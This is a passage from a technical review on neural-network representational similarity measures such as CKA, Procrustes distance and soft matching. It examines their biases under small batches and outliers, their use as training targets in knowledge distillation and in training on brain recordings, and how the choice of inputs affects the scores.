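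Cross-validated ridge regression scores could vary independently of angular Procrustes scores, and scale may be one reason. Dividing every entry of a table by a thousand doesn't change its angular Procrustes score, but it causes a ridge penalty of fixed size to suppress the fit almost entirely.

CKA and two common forms of RSA were also mostly independent of each other, although both closely tracked a third measure on the ordinary trained networks that Almudévar and Ortega compared. Reporting an RSA or Procrustes score can therefore add information when a network is trained on CKA.

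### What small batches do to the score

A researcher comparing two finished networks can use thousands of inputs, but during training the score is usually computed on one small batch. This can make the most permissive measures useless. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proved that a measure that ignores every invertible linear map gives the same score to all representations with at least as many units as there are inputs.

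The proof is short. Let X and Y be two tables with n rows and at least n columns, and suppose that in each table no row is a weighted sum of the others. Some invertible matrix M then turns X into Y. Since the measure ignores M, it has to give X and Y the same score against any target. (Centering the columns removes one independent direction, but the argument still works.)

When a batch has 256 inputs and the layer has 768 units, a linear map refitted on every batch fits the target perfectly from any full-rank representation, including that of an untrained network. R² therefore stays at 1 when the network changes slightly, so the gradient is zero and the target has no effect on training.

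The researcher can prevent a trivially perfect fit by using more inputs than units, computing the score on inputs held out of the fit, or keeping one map from batch to batch, although a learned map can do the matching in place of the network. A ridge penalty also prevents a perfect fit, but if the penalty is fixed, a network can raise its score just by scaling up its responses, because larger responses need smaller weights. For example, multiplying the original toy network's responses by ten raises its R² with the original from 0.75 to 0.9999 when the penalty κ is 2.

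CKA, Procrustes distance and soft matching escape the theorem because none of them ignores all linear maps, but small batches still inflate their scores. Suppose two tables with 768 units each contain nothing but independent Gaussian noise. Their expected scores are approximately:

| Measure | 256 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear predictivity, unregularized | 1 | 0.08 |
| NBS | 0.92 | 0.23 |
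| CKA | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Soft matching, correlation score | below 0.2 | 0.03 |

For NBS, the cause is the fitted rotation. In *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) showed that the rotation overfits when there are many units and few inputs, which makes the Procrustes distance too small. Halving the error takes about four times as many inputs. In the worst case, doubling the number of units may also require four times as many inputs to keep the error the same. They offer a corrected estimator with much less bias but more variance.

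CKA doesn't fit anything, so fitting can't explain its inflated scores. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, trace the inflation to terms that compare something with itself. Each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is an input's inner product with itself, and these entries are large in both matrices even if the matrices have nothing else in common.

A constant offset would be harmless in training, because it wouldn't change the gradient. But this one depends on the network. If someone shuffles the rows of one table at random, so that its responses no longer belong to the right inputs, the average CKA is

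CKA of a shuffled match = √(γ_X × γ_Y) / (n − 1)

where γ, the participation ratio, is the effective number of directions that a table's variance is spread over: (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ². Take a batch of 16 inputs and a target with γ = 10. A network with γ = 2 then scores 0.30 by chance, and one with γ = 10 scores 0.67. So a network can raise its CKA by spreading its variance more evenly, without learning anything about which inputs the target treats as similar.

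The usual correction for CKA's small-batch bias drops the diagonal of each similarity matrix. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses this correction and averages the corrected overlaps between matrices over many batches before dividing to get CKA. A loss of 1 − CKA normally divides within each batch, which leaves some bias even with the diagonal removed.

This correction also has a weakness when the target is a brain. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that it underestimates CKA when researchers record only some of the neurons. On average, it multiplies the true value by approximately

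1 / √((1 + (γ_X − 1)/p) × (1 + (γ_Y − 1)/q))

where p and q are the numbers of recorded neurons and the γ values describe the full populations. If two populations are perfectly aligned, each with γ = 300, recording 200 neurons from each gives a CKA of about 0.40. Chun and colleagues provide an estimator that corrects for the sampling of both inputs and neurons.

These corrections can reduce the bias but not eliminate it, because Xiong and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or squared Procrustes distance. One exists for the squared Centered Kernel Distance, which is the squared distance between the two centered Gram matrices without CKA's normalization. For brain recordings whose noise is correlated across neurons, this estimator needs two presentations of each stimulus, and many large datasets have only one.

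Xiong and colleagues propose this distance for comparing systems, but it might also suit training, because gradients from small batches would be correct on average. It would still give little weight to weak components. In the example with variances of 10, 3 and 1, losing the smallest component adds 2 to the squared distance, compared with 200 for the largest. Unlike CKA, the distance also depends on the overall scale of the responses.

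### Moving a few points

A few extreme inputs can dominate CKA for the same reason that a few strong components can. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that, when there are many inputs, moving one input's response far enough in one of two identical tables lowers the CKA between them to nearly zero.

A single outlying input can also raise the score between unrelated tables. Suppose two unrelated tables each hold random responses of 100 units to the same 1,000 inputs, with every response at a distance of about 1 from the center. Their CKA is about 0.09. Moving the response to one of these inputs to a distance of 30 in both tables raises CKA to about 0.97, even though the responses to the other 999 inputs are still unrelated. NBS rises less, from about 0.27 to 0.61.

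Davari and colleagues found that training arrives at this trick even without an explicit loss term for outliers. They took a convolutional network that classified small photographs with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further with one loss term that kept its outputs close to the original outputs and another that raised the CKA between its first and last layers. The two layers became highly similar by CKA, and accuracy fell only to 85.4%. Raising the CKA between all the layers at once gave 85.5%. The same method could also lower CKA with little loss of accuracy. A plot of the last hidden layer of the network with uniformly high CKA showed that training had pushed a group of images from a single class far away from everything else.

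In that experiment, both of the layers compared could change. When the target is fixed, as a brain recording or a frozen network is, the network being trained can't create a shared outlier. It can only exploit outliers the target already has, by placing the target's most extreme inputs correctly and neglecting the rest. How much this raises the score depends on the target, and a researcher can check by removing the most extreme inputs and recomputing the score.

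Another option is a measure that outliers can't dominate. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes comparing only the order of the distances between inputs. The effect of outliers then depends on their proportion of the inputs, not on how far away they are. But the order changes in jumps, so training on such a measure would require a smoothed version.

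### The same problem in trained networks

Two experiments from late 2026 trained networks on CKA and then checked what the score meant. Both address the worry that results from free tables might not carry over to networks, though neither exactly repeats the test by Cloos and colleagues.

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) fine-tuned Pythia language models of three sizes on 627 sentences that people had read in a brain scanner. The training loss included 1 − CKA between one layer and the scans, computed in batches of 16 sentences. Rahbar also trained models on scans shuffled across the sentences and on random noise, to find out how much of any gain came from the brain data.

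Training on the real scans raised CKA from 0.095 to 0.337, where the reliability of the scans would allow a maximum of about 0.54. Models trained on shuffled scans or noise reached as much as 0.31, and across the comparisons these controls recovered 83% to 92% of the score. The real scans added only 0.03 to 0.07 beyond the controls. This gain was statistically reliable, but Rahbar detected no improvement on a test of English grammar.

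Rahbar points out that a shuffled target scores about k/n against the real one, where k is the number of independent directions in the target and n is the number of sentences. This is the chance formula with variance spread evenly over k directions. Here k is 128, so the baseline is 128/627, or 0.20. Training on any of these targets plausibly led the models to spread their variance over more directions, which raises CKA with almost anything high-dimensional. Batches of 16 would make this more likely, because a batch that small contains little other information about the target.

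Training on shuffled data is an easy control for any similarity score. Without it, the rise from 0.095 to 0.337 would have looked as if the network had learned from the brain.

In *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026) trained networks to decode imagined movements from scalp recordings (EEG). To make different people's brain signals more alike, they added a loss term that rewarded high CKA between people. Training raised CKA within batches, but as the weight on the term increased from 0 to 30, agreement between people on held-out data, measured by RSA, fell from 0.153 to 0.135.

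Agreement fell, but the results varied a lot with the random seed, so they are stronger evidence that training didn't raise agreement than that it did harm. The gap between agreement and its estimated ceiling shrank by 0.057, but only because the ceiling fell by 0.074, so the smaller gap doesn't indicate success. Some of the failure may come from training with CKA and testing with RSA, which Cloos and colleagues found to be largely independent under optimization.

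### Soft matching is still untested

Cloos and colleagues did not include soft matching, and both 2026 experiments used only CKA. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* trained networks on soft matching, but no published study seems to have optimized noise toward a high soft-matching score and then checked what the result contained.

Such a test is feasible because a network can be trained on the soft-matching score using gradients. Thobani and colleagues describe the score as an expected correlation, with the transport plan giving the probability of each pair of units. For a fixed plan, the score is a weighted sum of correlations, which vary smoothly with the responses. A program could find the best plan, compute the gradient as if that plan were fixed, update the network and repeat. The gradient would be exact except where two plans tie for best.

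The formula suggests that the test would find a low soft-matching score for a layer that copies the recorded sites with only a small fraction of its units, even though those copies are enough for a high linear predictivity score. If 168 of a layer's 2,048 units copy 168 recorded sites and the rest are uncorrelated with the recordings, the copies contribute only 168/2,048, so the soft-matching score is about 0.08.

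Soft matching might do no better than NBS at detecting the loss of low-variance structure, depending on how that structure is spread over the units. In the earlier target, the components have variances of 10, 3 and 1. If each component has its own unit, replacing the smallest with noise leaves one of the three units carrying only noise, and the score drops to 0.67. But if four units each mix the three components in the same proportions, the same replacement leaves every unit with a correlation of 0.929, the same value that NBS gives. A network could therefore have a high soft-matching score while lacking a signal that contributes a little to every neuron.

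## Whether strict targets help or hinder learning

A target that is hard to game can still be a poor one to train on, because the network also has a task to learn, and a strict target may reward details that the task doesn't need or that the network lacks the capacity to represent. Some of the clearest evidence comes from knowledge distillation, in which researchers train a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher.

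### Restricting the projector

A student's layers are usually narrower than its teacher's, so researchers insert a projector, a learned map from the student's responses to the teacher's. They train it along with the student and discard it afterwards. The kind of map determines how strict the target is. With a linear projector, the teacher's responses only have to be linearly predictable from the student's. A projector with hidden layers makes the target even less strict.

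In *VkD*, Miles, Elezi and Deng (2024) compared several projectors, using a small vision transformer as the student and a convolutional teacher with about 14 times as many parameters. Two flexible designs, a multilayer network and an ensemble of projectors, beat a linear projector when training was short but fell behind it when training was longer. Miles and colleagues think a flexible projector eventually learns features of its own, which lower the loss without improving the student. Those features are lost when the projector is discarded at the end of training.

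They then allowed only orthogonal projectors, which leave the student's Gram matrix unchanged. Such a projector can rotate the student's responses within the teacher's wider space, but it can't stretch them or change which inputs lie close together. If the student places two photographs too far apart, only changing the student can fix that. With the best such projector, the squared gap between the projected responses and the teacher's table equals the squared Procrustes distance. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing linear predictivity and Procrustes distance as training targets.

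The stricter target improved accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.9% with the orthogonal projector, and to 78.3% when Miles and colleagues also standardized the teacher's responses. A student of the same design reaches 72.2% without a teacher, so most of the gain over that figure came from having a teacher at all.

In image generation, the orthogonal projector beat an earlier method only when the teacher's responses were whitened first. Miles and colleagues trained a generator on a tenth of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and scored its output by FID, which measures how far generated images differ from real ones (lower is better). The orthogonal projector alone scored 24.9, while the earlier method, which had an extra loss term to encourage diverse images, scored 18.0. Adding whitening lowered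 the projector's score to 16.9, so the best target of the three kept the rigid map but discarded the teacher's distribution of variance. One likely benefit is that weak features then count as much as strong ones.

### Removing the projector altogether

When student and teacher layers have the same width, researchers can leave out the projector and match the responses directly. *Understanding the Effects of Projectors in Knowledge Distillation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on CIFAR-100. The loss is one minus the cosine between the student's and the teacher's responses to an image, averaged over images and multiplied by a weight α. Without a projector, this target constrains individual units more strictly than soft matching does, because each student unit is assigned to one teacher unit from the start.

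Students trained without the teacher (α = 0) had the lowest test accuracy. As α rose, test accuracy improved, leveled off around α = 25 and then fell, while training accuracy fell throughout. Chen and colleagues conclude that the student lacked the capacity to copy the teacher's responses and fit the labels at once. Dropping the teacher halfway through training raised training accuracy but lowered test accuracy.

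Adding a projector, a linear map followed by a ReLU, raised both. The student with the projector also ended up closer to the teacher, as measured by CKA, than the student trained to match it directly. So a stricter loss can produce a less similar network if the student can't get near the target. The directly matched student also picked up the teacher's overconfidence in its predictions, while the student with the projector was better calibrated.

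Chen and colleagues also tried a projector on the networks' logits, the raw scores they assign to each class. These always have the same width, so nobody needs a projector to compare them, but adding one still improved the student. To see why, the researchers split the mismatch with the teacher into two parts, one for the correct class and one for the relative scores of the wrong classes:

| Student's logits | Mismatch on the correct class | Mismatch on the wrong classes |
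|---|---|---|
| Trained without a projector | 0.971 | 1.093 |
| Trained with one, before projection | 4.341 | 1.014 |
| Trained with one, after projection | 0.825 | 1.005 |

The projector accounted for most of the match with the teacher on the correct class, and the student's own match on that class became much worse. The student's match on the wrong classes improved slightly. Miles and colleagues treat whatever the projector learns in the student's place as a loss to the student, but here the student did better because it didn't have to learn some of it. A projector's freedom is therefore harmful only if the student needed to learn what the projector learned instead.

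The two studies are consistent if the best strictness lies somewhere between direct matching and an unrestricted map, but neither tested that whole range on one student. They also disagree about ensembles of projectors. Chen and colleagues recommend them, but in the longer runs by Miles and colleagues, ensembles did worse than a single linear projector.

### A student too small for its target

A small example shows where a strict target can conflict with learning. Suppose the target has three units that track features f1, f2 and f3 respectively. The features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The student has only two units, which already copy f1 and f2 exactly.

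If each feature has length one, XᵀY contains two ones and four zeros, so CKA is 2/(√2 × √3) = 0.816. NBS gives the same value. In soft matching, each student unit has half of the total weight, but its counterpart can take only a third. The remaining sixth from each unit goes to f3, where the correlation is zero, so the score is 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.667.

A loss of 1 − CKA therefore can't fall below 0.184. This limit does no harm by itself. No two-unit student can score higher on CKA or NBS, so neither measure's gradient pushes the student away from what it has learned.

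Soft matching is designed to reward matching units, but it still pulls the student away from two units that already match perfectly. If the student changes them to (2f1 + f3)/√5 and (2f2 + f3)/√5, its score rises to 0.745, the highest possible with two units. The student then no longer has a clean copy of any feature. A linear readout recovers five sixths of the variance of f1 and of f2, and one third of the variance of f3.

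A wider student can face a different conflict. Give it four units, three that copy the target and a fourth that tracks g, a feature that the task needs and the target lacks. The scores for all three students are:

| Student's units | Linear predictivity | CKA | NBS | Soft matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 and f2 | 0.667 | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.667 |
| Two mixed units | 0.667 | 0.801 | 0.812 | 0.745 |
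| f1, f2, f3 and g | 1 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.750 |

The last student gets a perfect score on linear predictivity because the fit can leave out g. The stricter measures all score it lower because g is a feature of its own. With the similarity weight λ at 1, silencing g would lower the similarity loss by 0.134 under CKA or NBS. If g reduces the task loss by less than that, training will silence it.

The student can raise CKA and NBS without changing which features its units respond to. If it shrinks g's responses tenfold and multiplies the unit's outgoing weights by ten, the output stays the same, but CKA rises to almost exactly 1 and NBS to 0.998. This rescaling doesn't raise soft matching's correlation score, which ignores the size of a unit's responses. To raise that score, the fourth unit has to start responding to the target's features.

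### Features packed differently across units

Superposition, the packing of many features into fewer units, makes strict matching even harder. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* calculates how much it lowers unit-by-unit matching scores. If each unit of one network represents a single feature and each unit of the other mixes n features equally, the best correlations fall to 1/√n, or 0.5 for four features. Two equally packed networks can also match poorly. If one network pairs features 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and 5 with 6, while the other pairs 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and 6 with 1, each unit shares only one of its two features with its best match, and the score is 0.5.

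To test whether this happens in training, the researchers trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units. The two networks in a pair differed only in their starting weights. At 32 units, both represented nearly all the features but packed them differently. In every pair, almost no unit had a counterpart in the other network whose mix of shared features correlated with its own above 0.5.

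The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, networks meant to unpack the features again, giving each its own unit. Comparing the unpacked features raised the soft matching score sharply for the pairs with 16 and 32 units but lowered it for the 8-unit pair, perhaps because those two networks had few features in common. In full-sized vision networks, unpacking raised the score in both tested layers of a vision transformer and in a late layer of a ResNet-50, but lowered it in a middle layer of the ResNet.

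Superposition limits linear regression as well as stricter measures, because a linear map can't fully recover six features from three units. In the example with shifted pairs, regression predicts each unit with a correlation of 0.71, which is higher than soft matching's 0.5 but still well below 1. Separating a network's features also improved linear predictions of one person's brain scans, by 13.9% for the ResNet and 3.5% for the transformer.

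These experiments compared networks that were already trained. If a researcher used soft matching as a training loss, it would reward the student for copying how the target packs features into units, as well as the features themselves. A student with a different number of units might have to pack the features differently. Training toward features unpacked with a sparse autoencoder could avoid this problem when the target is another network, but brain recordings usually contain too few voxels to train a reliable autoencoder.

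Training through a matching can also be unstable at the start, because a student's units are almost uncorrelated with the target's and chance largely decides which pairing is best. With 256 inputs, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the next batch can favor a different pairing. A unit might then move toward one recorded neuron at one step and toward another at the next. Keeping the same pairing for many batches would prevent this but might lock in a bad one. Finding the best pairing is also slow for wide layers, since the time standard exact methods need grows roughly with the cube of the number of units.

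### Training toward brains

Researchers who train networks on brain recordings have often avoided pairing units with neurons. *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* (2026) uses a CCA-based target to avoid this pairing in networks that learn to control arm movements. Others have chosen stricter targets that still ignore rotations, such as the CKA target Dapello and colleagues used with macaque recordings.

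Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, recorded thousands of neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of mice looking at photographs. They showed 5,000 photographs once each and another 100 ten times each. Responses to a single viewing were very noisy, so the researchers trained a separate network to predict them from the image and the mouse's eye and running movements, and used its predictions in place of the raw recordings.

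They gave unreliable neurons less weight, then computed the cosine between the predicted responses to each pair of photographs. They then trained a ResNet-18 to both classify small grayscale photographs and reproduce these cosines. A learned weighting determined which of five layers had to match, and it usually settled on a single layer, most often an early one.

Li and colleagues chose this target partly because it was stricter than fitting a linear readout from the network to the neurons. But they didn't train a network with a linear readout to test whether the extra strictness helped.

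On images with the heaviest random noise, the brain-trained network classified about 50% correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary one. It lost a little accuracy on clean images. The researchers also measured how much an attacker had to change an image to cause an error. The table gives the median for each network, both as the largest change to any one pixel and as the overall size of the change:

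| Training target | Largest pixel change | Overall change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Layer of another vision network | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The mouse target gave the most protection, but shuffling its similarities left at least half of the gain, and that part can't have come from how mice see particular photographs. Training on the raw recordings gave less protection against random noise than training on the predictions. The gains against attackers were small in absolute terms. Training directly on attacked images, the usual defense, raised the largest pixel change to 0.029, more than eight times the value for the mouse target.

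In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs while matching activity in one of seven areas along the human ventral stream. Matching areas later in the stream gave more protection against adversarial attacks. Networks trained on random noise or on shuffled brain responses did not show these gains. It isn't clear why shuffling removed the benefit here but not in the mouse experiment, which also used a different loss and set of images.

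Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, proposed that brain-trained networks learn from the brain data to rely more on the coarse structure of an image than on its fine detail. This reliance is much simpler than the brain's representation, and it might explain part of the benefit. If it explained all of the benefit, researchers could train networks to have it directly, without brain recordings.

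Shao and colleagues found that their more robust networks relied more on coarse structure (rank correlation 0.87), and even more clearly on a middle band of detail that people use to recognize objects (0.98). They then trained new networks to prefer each band by scrambling everything outside it in 30% or 50% of the training images. A preference for the middle band didn't help and sometimes hurt. A preference for coarse structure helped only modestly, even though it was much stronger than in the brain-trained networks. Neither preference made the networks much more similar to human brains. The networks therefore seem to have learned something from the brain target beyond which level of detail to use, but nobody has identified what.

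Resembling a brain more closely doesn't reliably make a network robust. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) compared 118 vision models, none of which they had trained on brain similarity themselves. A model's average score on the neural benchmarks explained at most 13% of the variation in its accuracy under attack. Some individual benchmarks explained much more, including two that use responses to textures in early visual areas. So which aspect of the brain a target measures may matter more than the overall score.

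### How hard to pull

The weight on a target matters as well as its strictness. Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, analyzed a simple case in which the right answer to a task is a weighted sum of the input's dimensions, plus noise. The brain responds only to some directions of the input. Training penalizes any part of the learned weights β that lies outside those directions:

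loss = task loss + λ‖(I − P)β‖²

P is the matrix that keeps only the part of β within the brain's directions, and m is the length of any part of the correct weights that lies outside them. If λ is extremely large, the model can't use that outside part, so its squared error stays at least m² above the unavoidable noise however many labeled examples it gets. With few examples, the restriction can still help, because the model has far fewer weights to estimate.

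Suppose an input has 4,096 dimensions, a brain responds to 410 of them, and the researcher knows these directions exactly. Suppose also that the noise has a variance of 1, the full set of correct weights has length 1, and m is 0.05. The strict penalty then helps up to about 1.5 million labeled examples and hurts beyond that. If m doubles to 0.1, the crossover drops to about 370,000 examples.

A researcher who adjusts λ to the amount of data can avoid this harm, but the benefit is still limited. Write d for the number of input dimensions, k for the number the brain responds to and σ² for the variance of the noise. With very large amounts of both brain and task data, Lewis and colleagues found that the brain data is worth a fixed number of extra labeled examples:

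value = σ²(d − k)² / (d × m²)

In this example, that is about 1.3 million. The advantage is large for someone with 100,000 labels and negligible for someone with a billion.

The theory also predicts a small benefit from brain data unrelated to the task, because the penalty shrinks weights that the model would otherwise estimate badly. This may partly explain why shuffled similarities helped in the mouse experiment. Relevant brain data helps by indicating which directions the model should ignore. Lewis and colleagues found that brain data can do more harm than good on some adversarial inputs, so the theory doesn't guarantee robustness against every attack. It also covers only linear models, and real networks may behave differently.

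### Guides that know nothing

If shuffled data can help, an improvement in training doesn't prove that the network has learned the target's content. In *Training the Untrainable*, Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024) went further by including untrained networks as targets. They chose networks that normally learn a task badly and added a loss of 1 − CKA between each student layer and a corresponding layer of a better-suited network, the guide. The guide's weights stayed fixed, either already trained on a task or still at their random starting values.

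For the ImageNet scores in the table, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses. The parity task is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of ones.

| Student and task | No guide | Trained guide | Untrained guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-block fully connected network, ImageNet | 1.65% | 7.50% | 13.10% |
| 3-block fully connected network, ImageNet | 34.09% | 43.01% | 39.47% |
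| Deep convolutional network without skip connections, ImageNet | 70.02% | 78.91% | 68.17% |
| Recurrent network, copying a sequence | 14.35% | 23.27% | 42.56% |
| Transformer, parity | 71.98% | 78.49% | 70.38% |

In the first and fourth rows, the untrained guide helped more than the trained one, although an untrained ResNet-18 classifies only 0.24% of ImageNet photographs correctly by this standard. Subramaniam and colleagues conclude that the guide passed on a bias built into its architecture. In the third and fifth rows, only the trained guide helped, so what it had learned seems to have mattered. In language modeling, a trained transformer guide reduced a recurrent network's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 69.2 to 40.0. An untrained transformer reduced it to 59.6, about a third of that improvement.

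Some evidence suggests that students pick up traits specific to their guide as well as a general benefit. When the researchers guided one copy of the 50-block network with a ResNet-18 and another with a vision transformer, the two copies' errors agreed about as much as the two guides' errors did.

But a guide can help even when its responses have no connection to the student's input. In a control experiment, Subramaniam and colleagues fed random noise to an untrained guide while the student, the 50-block network, processed photographs. The student was less accurate than with a guide that received the photographs, but it still did much better than without a guide, and it stopped overfitting.

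This may be another case of a network raising its CKA just by spreading its variance over more directions. When the guide receives fresh noise in every batch, the loss can reward only this spread on average. A network with 50 fully connected blocks may lose many of the differences between its inputs as they pass through the blocks, and rewarding the spread would help to preserve them. Rewarding it directly, without a guide, would test this explanation.

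The guide also seems to matter mostly at the start. Subramaniam and colleagues removed it after 150 training steps, and the student network still didn't overfit. They suggest that fully connected networks may just need better starting weights. If so, a researcher could use a similarity target briefly and then train on the task alone. But when Chen and colleagues removed the teacher halfway through training, their student networks did worse on test images.

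Subramaniam and colleagues also trained the 50-block network with RSA in place of CKA, using the cosine distance between inputs and a Pearson correlation between the two lists of distances. With a trained guide, the student reached 11.02% with RSA and 7.50% with CKA. With an untrained guide, it reached 11.74% with RSA and 13.10% with CKA. Neither measure was better for both guides, and both ignore rotations, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether strictness matters. All four students were far below the 89.24% that the trained ResNet-18 reached on its own.

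## Whether a close match shows that two systems compute alike

Some researchers doubt that the choice of measure matters as much as the arguments for strict and permissive measures both assume. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi argue that two systems that match linearly on a hard enough task will also match unit by unit, and they call the search for the right measure "a bit moot". Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, reach a similar view from experiments on speech, where the choice of inputs often mattered more than the choice of measure.

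If they are right, replacing CKA with a stricter training target will help less than either side expects. A harder problem would remain, because neither a close match nor a poor score establishes whether two systems compute alike.

### Reorganizing the units without changing the score

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) changed how a network's units divide up the work and checked whether similarity scores changed too. They trained small convolutional networks, with 800 units in the last hidden layer, to recognize handwritten digits, and added a clustering loss to half of them. For each unit, the training program identified a preferred digit, the one that produced the strongest average response. The clustering loss made units with the same preferred digit respond more alike and units with different preferred digits less alike.

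In the ordinary networks, a typical unit responds to several digits to different degrees. In the clustered networks, it responds mostly to one. Both kinds classify about 98.5% of digits correctly. With 20 networks of each kind, the averages were:

| Property | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with ordinary networks | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA with ordinary networks | 0.976 | 0.976 |
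| Procrustes R² with ordinary networks | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of unit organization to ordinary networks | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Overlap between the units used for different digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

RSA, CKA and Procrustes scores did not differ significantly between the clustered and ordinary networks, while the other three properties did. The ordinary column presumably compares networks that started from different random weights, since a network compared with itself would score 1. By RSA, CKA and Procrustes, then, the clustered networks were about as similar to ordinary ones as ordinary ones are to each other.

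Bertram and colleagues measured how much a network relies on each unit by multiplying the unit's response by the effect that a small change in that response would have on the network's score for a digit. The clustered networks relied on fewer units for each digit and shared fewer of them between digits. The entropies they report correspond to about 372 equally important units per digit in the ordinary networks and 316 in the clustered ones (taking natural logarithms).

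Bertram and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network have fundamentally different internal architectures. That seems too strong for a drop from 372 units to 316. The loss of accuracy on blurred digits was significant only when they averaged over several strengths of blur. The clustering loss also changed both the units' tuning and the connections between them, so it is unclear which change produced the other differences. And the similarity scores did fall when the clustering loss was given five times as much weight, to 0.90 for RSA and 0.94 for CKA, although accuracy barely changed.

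The experiment provides little evidence about stricter measures, because Bertram and colleagues tried neither soft matching nor linear predictivity. Their own measure of unit organization, based on the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, applies a kind of RSA to the table's columns instead of its rows. It computes how differently every two units within a network respond, then searches for the pairing of units across the two networks that makes these differences agree best. It doesn't require paired units to respond to the same inputs, so two networks with equally tight clusters of units could get a perfect score even if the units for "3" in one were paired with the units for "8" in the other.

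Soft matching would probably have detected the clustering, because it compares the tuning of single units. But networks with different starting weights also differ unit by unit, so someone would need to test whether clustered networks match ordinary ones less well than ordinary ones match each other. Until then, the result is evidence only against measures that ignore rotations.

Bertram and colleagues also compared small groups of neurons from the mouse retina and visual cortex with the full recorded populations. A well-chosen 5% of the neurons (about 57 of 1,139 in the retina) was enough to bring RSA and CKA close to their maximum. A network trained on either score could therefore get most of the reward by matching a small and unrepresentative part of the target. But the retina comparison covered only 48 combinations of pattern and direction, and more varied stimuli might have required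 more neurons.

### Choosing the inputs

Khaous and Wisniewski worked on vowels because phoneticians know how vowels should be arranged without using a network. Each vowel has two main resonances, which depend on how high and how far back the tongue is. Plotting one resonance against the other places each vowel at a point on a plane, and a table of the distances between the points serves as the reference.

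They took recordings in 15 languages and computed 27 representations of them, using trained speech and audio models, audio compressors, untrained networks, simple features of the sound spectrum, and a vision model as a control. For each representation, they averaged the responses to all instances of each vowel and used RSA to compare the distances between vowels with the reference. The median score was 0.90 for the trained speech and audio models, 0.85 for the spectral features and 0.50 for the untrained networks.

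Khaous and Wisniewski wanted to measure how far a trained model beats the spectral features. Their English data has 28 vowel categories, so they could draw 500 random subsets at each of six sizes and recompute this gap. The gaps from two subsets of five vowels differed by 0.146 on average, while the gap they were trying to measure was only 0.0545. Increasing the number of vowels from five to 28 changed the gap by only 0.005.

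Random subsets may be less sensible than the ones a phonetician would pick. When Khaous and Wisniewski kept only subsets whose vowels were spread out about as much as those of real languages, the variation fell by a fifth but was still about twice the size of the gap.

Why can't a better measure fix this? Invariance concerns the columns of a table, while the choice of inputs concerns its rows. Let S be the matrix that selects rows and averages them into categories, so that the measure m compares SX with SY. If m ignores rotations, then for every rotation Q

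m(SXQ, SY) = m(SX, SY)

This holds for any S, so it does not limit how much the score can change when S changes. The same argument applies if Q is a permutation or any other map that the measure ignores. A poor choice of inputs can therefore mislead a researcher whether the measure is strict or permissive.

The animals from the first toy example show how large the effect can be. The target has one unit for size and one for fur, and the network being scored has only the size unit. Suppose half the animals are large, and size and fur are unrelated. The scores then depend on how many of the animals have fur:

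| Measure | Half have fur | 19 in 20 have fur |
|---|---|---|
| Linear predictivity | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| CKA | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| NBS | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Soft matching | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Soft matching's correlation score ignores how much each unit varies, so scaling a unit's activations up or down doesn't change it. But if every animal in the comparison has fur, the unit that tracks fur has the same activation for all of them, and no measure can distinguish it from a unit that tracks nothing.

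The evidence that inputs matter more than measures has two limits. First, Khaous and Wisniewski compared only RSA, CKA and Procrustes, which all ignore rotations or nearly do. These three measures ranked the 27 representations in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, but linear predictivity and soft matching might have disagreed much more. Second, the choice of vowels always changed the size of the gap, but it changed the ranking more than the choice of measure did only when there were few categories. With 14 English vowels, the rankings from two random subsets agreed more closely (0.93) than those from RSA and Procrustes did on the same language (0.87). With five vowels, the agreement between subsets dropped to 0.54. Spanish, Mandarin and Polish each have about five vowels.

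When a network is trained on a similarity measure, the choice of probe inputs helps determine what it learns to match. The inputs have to vary on any distinction that matters, and often enough to affect the score. How they are grouped matters too. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English vowels into 12 categories, every representation scored higher, but the six weakest gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest only 0.03. With a similarity loss computed on such broad categories, a poor network would gain less from improving.

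Rules for excluding inputs can have similar effects. Researchers often discard very short vowels because their resonances are hard to measure. Polish was the only language where the spectral features beat the trained models, and raising the minimum vowel duration from 0 to 100 milliseconds reduced the features' lead from 0.047 to 0.002.

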